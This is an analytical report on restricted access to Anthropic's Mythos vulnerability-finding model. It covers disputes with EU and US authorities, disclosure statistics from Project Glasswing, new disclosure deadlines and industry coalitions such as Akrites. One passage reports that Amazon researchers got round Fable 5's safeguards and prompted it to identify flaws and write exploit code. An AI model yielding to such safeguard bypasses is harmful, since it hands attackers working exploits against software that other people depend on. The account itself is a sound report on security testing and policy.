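American and British authorities heard about Mythos early. Anthropic was already discussing it with US officials when it announced Glasswing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called a meeting with the heads of the largest American banks to discuss it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried Mythos itself. According to *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), British banks received a briefing in May, but Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at the end of that month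 that they had not yet arranged access.

Eurozone banks still had no access to Mythos on 8 May. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that a European Commission spokesman said on 17 April that the Commission was discussing the models with Anthropic. Later that month Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks could not realistically test their systems against an attacker who had Mythos unless they had it too. Eurozone finance ministers discussed the problem on 4 May but reached no agreement with Anthropic.

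On 6 May a committee of the European Parliament debated the model's risks. Anthropic did not attend and blamed the short notice, which the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called "extremely worrying", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Within days OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own comparable model. At a plenary debate on 19 May the main political groups argued that Europe depended too heavily on foreign AI and called for investment in European alternatives, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026).

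Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, suggested that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy, rather than acting out of hostility to Europe. He said Britain's institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". The distributions' list screens newcomers on similar grounds. Law's explanation accounts for Anthropic's choice of testers but not for the absence of eurozone banks, which needed the model to examine their own systems.

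Anthropic relented at the end of May, telling the Commission over a weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA said the two sides were still negotiating the conditions. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one open question was how far an American company could see into EU systems when European bodies used its model. Any government that scans its own software with a foreign company's AI faces the same question, because the scan can show the company where the software is weak.

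### The American directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing members received it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

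The department relied on its power to control exports of technology that might reach a foreign military or spy agency. It gave no official explanation, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Anthropic traced the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known, and said public models could find them too.

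Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The two had quarrelled during the winter over military use of Claude, and early in June they clashed over Glasswing's membership. According to Financial News (2026), White House officials told the *Washington Post* that they had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, but that Anthropic then disclosed about 50 more and did not name them for several days. The officials also objected to a South Korean telephone company with alleged ties to China, and Anthropic withdrew the company's access at the White House's request.

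The company was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, and it denied having ties to the country. American officials were apparently more worried about its parent, SK Group, which has large Chinese interests. But ownership alone doesn't explain the decision, because SK hynix belongs to the same group and had received access in the same expansion. The Korea Internet and Security Agency was also a member, according to WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, so South Korea had a government agency in the project while the EU was still negotiating.

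The order did not cover older models, so it affected the first members less. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial equipment, both kept Mythos Preview, but ENISA lost its access. ENISA was still negotiating in early June, so it may never have started using the model.

About 100 security professionals, including Katie Moussouris and Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, quickly signed an open letter arguing that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department what risk it had seen and whether it would treat rival models the same way.

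On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to readmit other partners, including foreign ones, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

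A European Parliament committee finally questioned an Anthropic employee on 14 July. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that members asked about Europe's reliance on American models. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models. ENISA had waited 93 days after Mythos 5 reached its first users, longer than the 90 days Project Zero allows for fixing a vulnerability.

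### From invitation to application

In August Anthropic began to widen access without handing over the model. It reasoned that users who can steer the model pose the greatest danger, and that those who receive only a list of flaws or a suggested patch can do much less harm. From 21 August, companies with an enterprise subscription could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Security firms would also be able to build the model into their products. Small vendors no longer needed an invitation to have their code examined, but they needed the subscription and staff to handle the results.

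On 6 October Anthropic began accepting applications for Mythos through its Cyber Verification Program, which already gave vetted security workers fewer restrictions on other Claude models. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. "Defense Access" covers work such as checking whether a reported flaw is real, and is open to individuals, including volunteer maintainers. They need a paid plan, identity documents and possibly a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. "Red Team Access" is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission. "Specialized Access" is for a few teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to this top level.

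In Anthropic's test of 50 security tasks on a related model, Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked 46 at the lowest level and none at the middle one, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). One of the thumbnail library's volunteers could therefore use Mythos to check a report, but probably not to build a working attack that would prove the flaw serious. The middle level favours established firms. A testing company can qualify by belonging to FIRST or by being credited in a recent CVE record. Otherwise it needs at least a year in business, two certified testers and evidence of past work.

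| Who | Access to a Mythos model | Days after 7 April | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partners and more than 40 others | by 7 April | 0 | Anthropic |
| About 150 more organisations | from 2 June, after security checks | 56 or more | Anthropic |
| Enterprise customers, scan results only | 21 August | 136 | Anthropic |
| ENISA | confirmed 10 September | 156 | The New Indian Express |
| Vetted applicants, including individuals | from 6 October | 182 or more | Anthropic |

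### Was a small circle justified?

Anthropic restricted Mythos to give the makers of the most widely used software time to repair as much as they could before similar models became common. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Releasing Mythos at once would have helped attackers exploit flaws that were still open. According to a congressional letter published by Rep. Latta's office, more than 99 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had found had no patch on 7 April. Simon Willison, an independent developer with no role in the programme, thought the restriction sounded "necessary".

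A small group with access can also protect people outside it. When Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw that Mythos found, every customer who installs the update benefits, in any country. Two large banks without access counted on this. ING, the largest Dutch bank, worked with vendors inside Glasswing to put protections in place, and the Swiss bank UBS kept in close contact with technology partners that were testing the model.

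But suppliers can't repair everything a bank runs. Many banks rely on fragmented systems that are sometimes decades old, and no outside company has reason to scan code that only one bank uses. JPMorganChase could examine such code in April, but ING could not. Large American banks therefore gained an advantage over European competitors and smaller American banks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access. As with Joyent in 2018, the complaint is based on timing, and none of these banks reported an attack that access would have prevented.

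Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned in April that immediate, broad access to the model could endanger the excluded Swiss banks, because the volume of findings might overwhelm their incident-response staff. curl's experience supports this. The argument is a reason to admit banks gradually, with time to prepare, but it applies equally to American banks, so it doesn't justify giving them access first.

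Critics also said that Mythos was less special than Anthropic claimed. The open letter called models in Mythos's class "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". In its own tests during the export dispute, Anthropic found that three other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify every flaw in Amazon's report. Those flaws were simple, and Anthropic was trying to get its products back on sale, so the result is weak evidence about harder flaws.

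This criticism partly weakens the complaint from foreign banks. If public models could find the same flaws, the banks lost little by waiting for Mythos, and the American order kept little from attackers. Tests by Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, suggest that both sides were partly right. Other leading models found some of the same bugs as Mythos but could not turn them into working attacks, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Mythos could also combine several minor flaws into a serious one, though it still produced many false alarms, especially in C and C++ code. A bank using a public model could therefore have found many of its own flaws in April, but would have had more trouble deciding which to fix first.

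## Project Glasswing: what happened to the findings

Glasswing's members mostly examined their own software, but Anthropic also used Mythos and its other Claude models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In an update on 22 May 2026, Anthropic wrote that software security had once depended on how fast people could find flaws, but now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them. According to the company's own records, repairs lag behind the findings.

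### From candidate to repair

Anthropic (2026) publishes its counts on a disclosure dashboard. A finding starts as a candidate, which is any crash or suspected flaw that Claude reports before a person has looked at it. Anthropic sends some candidates to six outside security firms it has hired, giving priority to those that look most serious. A firm reproduces the problem, judges whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Other findings go to the maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for everything.

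| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (high and critical only) | 6,376 | not comparable |
| Judged real | 1,587 (high and critical only) | 6,009 | not comparable |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Of those, sent without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 | 2 |
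| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |
| Source | Anthropic, Coopersmith | Anthropic | |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to Openwall's public mailing list, quotes the dashboard's May totals for reports, projects and patches. In the 164 days between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws, about 21 a day, while maintainers fixed 532 more, about three a day. Reported flaws without a known fix grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix those, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The share of reports with a fix doubled, however, from 6 to 12 per cent.

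Most findings have not reached a maintainer. By November the outside firms had reviewed 17 per cent of the candidates, and new ones were arriving faster. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 candidates on 8 September, so about four-fifths of the increase between May and November came in the eight weeks after that. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that the firms judged real. Some of the others were duplicates or faults that a maintainer would be unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says that many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report.

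Maintainers have also received more reports than the 5,087 on the dashboard. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it discovered in the autumn that many of its reports duplicated others it had sent, and stopped counting the duplicates. In October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, but the November dashboard lists 3,225. If duplicates explain most of the gap, maintainers were getting closer to 30 reports a day than 21, and had to read about 1,700 reports before they could identify them as duplicates.

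### Why the patch count is too low

Maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory or answering the report. Anthropic has Claude search for these fixes, so the total leaves out any that Claude misses.

Many reports are also too recent to judge. If Anthropic sent them at an even pace, about 1,900 of the 5,087 were less than 90 days old on 2 November and still within its deadline. Others will never lead to a patch because the maintainers don't want to repair what they describe. The firms count a flaw as real even if it lies outside what the project tries to defend against, or in code that attackers can't normally reach. Nobody had checked the 3,225 direct reports before they went out, and curl later received 45 and accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

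However, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched if a fix appears after its report, so the 629 probably include some fixes made in response to someone else's report.

### What partners found in their own software

These totals exclude the flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products. By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with the help of an earlier Claude model two versions before. In October The Hacker News reported a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws for Project Glasswing.

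The 129,000 should not be added to the 37,966 open-source candidates, most of which are unverified, or compared with the 10,000 reported in May, which left out everything below high severity. Outsiders also can't check the partners' total because, as Cornelißen points out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products quietly, without anything appearing on the dashboard.

Companies patch flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. It attributed the difference to these customers repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The fixes may also differ in difficulty. A company that scans its own code can decide how much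 to look for and assign people to fix what it finds, while a volunteer project can't control how many reports Anthropic sends or assign people to handle them.

### VulnCheck's count

On 9 November VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment by its researcher Patrick Garrity. He counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, or 0.6 per cent. Only 15 of the fixes had come since September, while Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings over the same two months. He also counted 1,654 duplicates (1,670 in his table), nearly eight for every fix, and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Garrity called this "a staggering failure". Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the criticism two days later.

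VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article with an advertisement for its products, so it has a reason to present the numbers dramatically. It did copy them correctly from Anthropic, but whether they support the criticism depends on what Anthropic counts under each heading.

Garrity's count of fixes comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 findings that it has reported or plans to report. At first each entry shows little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but it lets anyone check later that Anthropic has not altered the description. Anthropic names the project and the kind of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. Garrity's statement that 19 per cent of the findings "have been made public" is misleading, since for most of them only the hash, a date and a severity rating are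 public.

The ledger marks 217 entries as "fixed", a label that Anthropic's glossary does not define. The dashboard's 629 "patched" flaws are all those for which maintainers released a fix after the report. According to Cornelißen, the 217 are part of the 629. The other 412 seem to be listed in the ledger as "disclosed", because the 217 "fixed" entries and the 4,866 reported entries in Poireault's breakdown add up to within four of the dashboard's total for reports. Garrity's figure therefore leaves out about two-thirds of the known fixes. He had also traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about twice the number of "fixed" entries, which was a clue that his figure was too low. But Anthropic created the confusion by publishing two different totals and defining only one.

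Dividing fixes by all findings also makes the result look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix a candidate that nobody has sent them. They had fixed at least 12 per cent of the flaws they had received, which is still low but 20 times Garrity's figure.

The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 because Anthropic relabelled its own records. Garrity took the rise as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but a duplicate in Anthropic's ledger is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. If somebody else already knew of the bug, Anthropic marks the finding "withdrawn", a label it also uses for findings it has retracted and entries whose details it has edited. So at most 419 entries, or 6 per cent, had been withdrawn because somebody else already knew of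 the bug. The relabelling does not excuse the programme, since maintainers had already received many of the duplicates.

He also asked how Anthropic's true-positive rate could have risen from 90.8 to 94.2 per cent while duplicates and withdrawals piled up. The rate is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real bugs (6,009 of 6,376). Duplicates of real bugs and bugs that maintainers decline to fix still count as real, so neither can lower the rate. It is therefore a weak measure of how useful the findings are to maintainers. Anthropic calls the rate only one proxy for impact and the number of patches a more reliable one. The rate also can't be applied to the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed, because Anthropic sends the apparently serious ones for review first.

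Finally, Garrity argues that the danger was overstated because attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws with CVE records. But Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can repair them before anyone attacks. The low number of known attacks could mean that the flaws were never very dangerous, that maintainers repaired them in time, or that nobody noticed other attacks.

### How serious are the flaws?

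Claude's severity ratings are a poor guide to which reports maintainers should open first, because they mark nearly all findings as urgent. In an analysis quoted by VulnCheck and relayed by Cornelißen, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that high. If both figures cover the same findings, maintainers downgraded at least four in ten.

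The dashboard suggests far closer agreement, but it compares Claude's ratings with those of a different group of judges, the outside firms. The two gave the same rating to 88 per cent of 1,868 findings. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96 per cent high or critical. They agreed with Claude on only 170 of the 302 findings it called critical.

In May the firms had agreed far less often. Of the 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical, they confirmed 62 per cent at that level and judged 9 per cent not to be real flaws. Claude may have improved since then, but the November comparison probably overstates the agreement. It includes only reviewed findings that are in the ledger, and Anthropic reports the most serious ones first, so findings that a firm had downgraded were less likely to reach the ledger.

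Anthropic attributes the gap between Claude's severity ratings and maintainers' ratings to projects' own rules, which Claude does not know. For instance, maintainers of a program that only reads files its user created may treat a crash on a malformed file as a nuisance. Many of the downgraded findings are still real bugs, but a project that trusts Claude's ratings will fix nuisances while a dangerous flaw waits.

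### OSS Scanner

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months but reviewed only about 6,000. The company launched OSS Scanner on 8 October to get round this bottleneck. Its strongest models regularly scan a project's code free of charge and email the results to the maintainers with no human check. On one academic test, the share of flaws that models found rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to more than 85 per cent in 2026.

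Maintainers must apply to join. Anthropic checks by hand that each applicant is a core maintainer, and accepts established projects that matter to many users' security. According to *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026), each report explains the flaw, includes a way to reproduce it and, where possible, suggests a patch. Other AI agents check the findings before they are sent. Nine projects, including Homebrew and Bitcoin Core, were listed two days after the launch.

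Anthropic had its usual reviewers check the quality of 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report in the normal way, 11 to be real but duplicates, and one to be false. This result is impressive, but it covers an early version of the scanner and excludes medium- and low-severity findings, which took up most of curl's time. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, an encryption library, said that all but two of the 74 reports his project received (97 per cent) were valid and that five (7 per cent) became CVE records, meaning they were vulnerabilities that needed a public warning. The pattern at curl was much the same.

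Cornelißen, who runs a smaller scanning service, objects that OSS Scanner leaves maintainers to check the findings as well as write the fixes. He concedes that nobody has to join and that maintainers had been asking for the raw findings. A project with its own security team can check a report quickly if the report includes working code that triggers the flaw.

His other objections are harder to answer. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, since an overwhelmed project would gain nothing from more reports. But the two volunteers behind the thumbnail library must wait until an outside firm gets to their flaw, while better-staffed projects are told at once. Being fair to maintainers conflicts here with being fair to users, because the users of a neglected library are probably the least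 protected.

The terms also put nearly all the risk on the project. Maintainers must verify every report and patch themselves, and Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000. Maintainers must also keep the reports confidential until they have fixed the flaws. Curl's rule is to put less serious flaws straight into public issues. It applied that rule to Anthropic's 45 reports, which is hard to reconcile with the confidentiality requirement.

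Unreviewed reports also had no deadline unless Anthropic later confirmed the finding by hand, which started a 90-day limit. A deadline on unchecked claims would be unfair, but without one, a real flaw can sit in a long email that nobody finishes reading, and no one outside the project will know to ask about it.

### Anthropic's deadlines for 2027

Anthropic announced on 16 November that it will soon shorten its disclosure deadlines considerably for reports that a person has checked. Its old policy assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that two finders would rarely discover the same flaw. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that neither assumption still holds.

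Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the rules for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to publish a high- or critical-severity flaw after 30 days and any other after 45, or when a fix comes out if that is sooner. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or seven more for a flaw under attack. Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's severity rating if the two disagree.

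Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw to the thumbnail library's two volunteers on 4 January. If neither has answered by 19 January, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC. The flaw becomes public on 3 February, or on 17 February if the volunteers are working on it and ask for an extension. If they release a fix on 25 January, Anthropic will usually wait until 24 February to publish the full technical details. Under the old policy, the volunteers would have had until 4 April.

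| | Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days | No fixed limit |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days | No fixed limit |
| Flaws under attack | 7 days | 7 days | May publish without consent |
| No answer from the maintainer | Coordinator after 30 days | Coordinator after 15 days | May publish or tell a public body |
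| Full details after a fix | 45 days | 30 days | No fixed limit |
| Source | Zorz | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Reports made before January keep the 90-day limit. Anthropic had not published some serious flaws that had already passed that limit, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days. Anthropic expects to negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can be fixed only by changing an internet standard.

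Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for severe flaws, while Project Zero sets deadlines regardless of severity. Anthropic also leaves much more open to negotiation. Silvanovich wrote that the parts of Project Zero's old policy that required vendors to agree were "quickly becoming unmanageable" as the number of flaws grew. Anthropic now has to settle extensions, severity ratings and the pace of reports with hundreds of projects, most of which have fewer staff than Project Zero's usual vendors.

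The change may also mean more work for coordinators. As of 2 November, maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. Some of these had only just arrived, and the rule would not cover unreviewed ones. But even a few hundred would be a lot of work for an organisation that looks for missing contacts one project at a time.

### OpenAI's policy

Under its September 2025 policy, OpenAI normally publishes a flaw only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the maintainer can't be reached or hasn't acted with appropriate diligence, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. It may also choose to tell government response teams instead of the public.

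A volunteer might prefer this because there is no fixed deadline. But neither the maintainer nor anyone downstream can predict when the secrecy will end, since "appropriate diligence" could mean three weeks or a year. With Anthropic, a distribution that hears of a report at least knows roughly when the details will come out.

By default, OpenAI also avoids filing flaws in public trackers, while curl and the Linux kernel now want many AI-found flaws filed publicly. OpenAI says it will generally follow a project's own procedure, so it would probably file them publicly, though its policy doesn't require it to.

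During the embargo, OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software and alerts its own teams if it does. This is a reasonable precaution that any finder could take, but it gives the finder a head start that nobody has to approve. A company that finds thousands of flaws in widely used software gets that head start thousands of times.

### Do the deadlines fit the repairs?

In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a flaw of high or critical severity, which would fit easily within 30 days. But only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported had been patched by then, and the average leaves out the rest. If half of all flaws take two weeks to fix and half take 20 weeks, the average after six weeks will be two weeks.

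The November figures are better evidence, and they show that two weeks is not a typical repair time. All 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May were at least 164 days old by 2 November. Even if all 629 known patches had been for those flaws, 967 of them, or 61 per cent, would still have had no known fix. Some of the 967 will be repeats, unimportant bugs or repairs that Claude missed, and the figure includes less serious flaws, which maintainers may reasonably leave until later. Even so, many reports go unrepaired for more than five months.

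The new deadlines apply only to reviewed reports. Anthropic sent about 8.5 of these a day between May and November. Even if every known fix in that period had been for a reviewed report, at least five reports a day would have had no known fix. At that rate, if maintainers' behaviour did not change, more than 150 flaws a month would reach the deadline without a known fix. Project Zero had published 95 unfixed flaws in its whole history up to July 2025.

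Anthropic may be counting on the deadline to change that behaviour, as Project Zero's deadline did with large vendors, but volunteer projects have no spare staff. Anthropic also includes suggested patches where it can, which should help more. If GNOME's experience is typical, a 30-day limit will mostly affect flaws that nobody was going to fix in private.

The main protection for volunteers is Anthropic's promise not to send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a pace it can sustain. Maintainers had asked for this, and several told Anthropic in the spring that they needed more time to design patches. But pacing means Anthropic holds some flaws longer before reporting them. If the firms confirmed 20 flaws in the thumbnail library and its volunteers agreed to take two a month, Anthropic would report the last pair nine months after the first, and the deadline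 for that pair would start only then. Those two flaws could stay secret for ten months, even though Anthropic shortened its deadline because it no longer expects flaws to stay secret that long.

In May, Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. By November, between 193 and 4,147 confirmed flaws of all severities were waiting to be reported. The lower figure is the number of ledger entries that Anthropic had not yet reported, and the higher is the number of confirmed findings that had not gone out as reviewed reports. Anthropic does not publish how long these flaws have waited.

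## Shared response teams and ready-made fixes

By November 2026 maintainers had more than 4,000 reports from Anthropic with no known fix, because too few people could check and fix the vulnerabilities AI systems were finding. Several companies and foundations tried to add capacity that year. The Linux Foundation's Akrites puts a shared response team between finders and maintainers. GitHub and Microsoft tested the narrower idea of filtering AI findings before any maintainer saw them. Both efforts are meant to send maintainers fewer reports and more fixes.

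### How Akrites works

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites on 25 June. Its 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one, include Anthropic and OpenAI, the large cloud companies, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, the telecoms firms Ericsson and Vodafone, and the non-profit Rust Foundation. Seven founding members were also launch partners in Project Glasswing, so they had been using Mythos to find flaws for months.

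Members pay a fee in one of three tiers with different benefits, and each lends one to ten engineers, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). The founders would therefore supply between 19 and 190 engineers. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, provides the seed money. The DropTimes' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response* reports that Alpha-Omega, the foundation and OpenSSF had also announced $12.5 million in grants in March, saying that maintainers lacked the means to deal with a surge of automated findings.

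Akrites covers open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. The launch statement mentions banks, hospitals, power grids and governments as users of such software but lists no projects. The response team uses lists of issues that members draw up to decide which reports to handle first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). If no member uses the thumbnail library, its flaws may wait a long time.

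If a member bank does use the library and finds a flaw in it with an AI model, the bank must send a patch with its report. The response team reproduces the problem, tests the patch and uses a language model to look for duplicates. Its engineers then take the flaw and the patch to the two volunteers, under whatever embargo the project's policy allows. Akrites publishes the details once the embargo ends and the volunteers have accepted the patch.

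| Stage | What happens | Who knows of the flaw by then |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Members, AI tools and outside finders send reports | The finder and the response team |
| Deduplication and validation | The team removes repeats and tests the exploit and the patch | The same |
| Remediation | Engineers bring the patch to the maintainers for review | The project's maintainers as well |
| Synchronised disclosure | Akrites and the project release the fix and the details | Distributions shortly before, then everyone |

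Francis Perron, who directs the response team, told the oss-security mailing list that the team would not normally pass on raw findings and would have a patch ready before contacting a project. He also promised to involve maintainers early in developing fixes, which will be hard if the patch is written before they are contacted. A finished patch saves a volunteer work, but the volunteer may have wanted to solve the problem differently.

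Akrites received thousands of reports in its first two months, but many were duplicates, and the total is a poor measure of how many flaws were repaired. In August its engineers were still auditing the software meant to handle the reports, which builds on a system CERT/CC released in 2020 for coordinating disclosure among many parties. Christopher Robinson, the group's chief technology officer, expected it to start accepting automated reports in September.

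Robinson has a much more ambitious target: a system that can take in tens of thousands of reports and produce between a few dozen and several hundred patches a day. Between May and November, maintainers fixed about three of Anthropic's findings a day. If each patch takes an hour to review, 100 patches a day would need more than 12 full-time reviewers, drawn from maintainers who are already short of time. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which had not joined any of the new coalitions, told Infosecurity Magazine that starting and promoting such a project is much easier than coordinating disclosure at scale.

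### Do members learn of flaws first?

Engineers on loan from a bank or a cloud company will read about unrepaired flaws in software that their employers run. The Linux kernel's security team has the same conflict of interest and forbids its members to tell their employers. Members of the distributions' list may use what they learn only to prepare fixes for their users. In Akrites' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, the founders call confidentiality "non-negotiable" and compare an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package to a weapon. But neither the letter nor the launch statement contains a rule against telling an employer. Akrites does use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how far recipients may share information, and could use them to impose such a rule.

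Such a rule would also limit what governments learn. Cisco and Ericsson, for example, sell products in China, where a supplier must report flaws in its products to the ministry within two days. If a Cisco engineer on loan to Akrites told colleagues at Cisco about a flaw in a library that Cisco ships in China, the company would probably have to report it, perhaps weeks before a fix came out. If the engineer told nobody, Cisco could more plausibly argue that it did not know about the flaw.

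Attackers can use AI to turn a published fix into an attack quickly, so the founders of Akrites promise to judge it by how many systems have the patch. They also promise to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can strike. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, backed "a mechanism" for this at the launch. Helping these operators early follows the second standard of fairness, under which early notice goes to those whom a late warning would harm. But JPMorganChase is both a member and an operator of critical infrastructure, and the founders have not said how they would choose between a large bank that pays dues and a small hospital that doesn't.

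More insiders mean more chances of a leak, as the founders acknowledge in their letter. With the illustrative 1 per cent chance of a leak per person, the risk is about 17 per cent if 19 engineers see a flaw and 85 per cent if 190 do. Real leak rates seem to be far lower, but the comparison shows why it matters whether Akrites limits each report to the few people working on it.

The advantage for paying members is much clearer in Athena, which the software company Chainguard launched in mid-June. BNY and JPMorganChase had told Chainguard that AI models were finding flaws in open-source packages faster than the banks could fix them. Athena's members now pool such findings. According to Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, the company then patches the flaws privately and gives members repaired versions before disclosure, while members that run networks and security products put other protections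 in place. Lorenc lists coordinated disclosure to the upstream project last.

If Athena follows that order, a bank could be running a repaired thumbnail library before the library's two volunteers know it needs repair. The usual practice is to first tell the people who can fix the original. Athena's approach protects its members quickly, and its fixes eventually go upstream. Until then, everyone else is exposed to a flaw that more than a dozen companies may know about. In early July Lorenc said that Athena had processed over 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42 per cent of them high or critical in severity. He did not mean that Athena had fixed them all, and Akrites' experience suggests that some were duplicates.

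### Does Akrites duplicate the distributions list?

On the oss-security list, Albert Veli worried that Akrites would duplicate the private distributions list and split the community between two systems. Coopersmith replied that the distributions list is involved only in the last of Akrites' four stages, after a project has confirmed and fixed a flaw. He hoped Akrites would send finished fixes through that list instead of creating a new forum, but noted that plenty of software outside the distributions would need another route. Perron agreed the same day and said his team was already looking into working with the distributions.

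That answers Veli's objection, provided Akrites keeps to it. But the earlier stages overlap more, because Akrites, Athena and other new coalitions all collect and check findings. IBM and Red Hat started Lightwell, which repairs the particular versions that paying customers run, and a group of banks started OSERA, which does similar work on shared software. Akrites wants to be the hub that all of them use to reach maintainers. If they agree, a volunteer maintainer will deal with one partner instead of having Akrites as an additional group to deal with.

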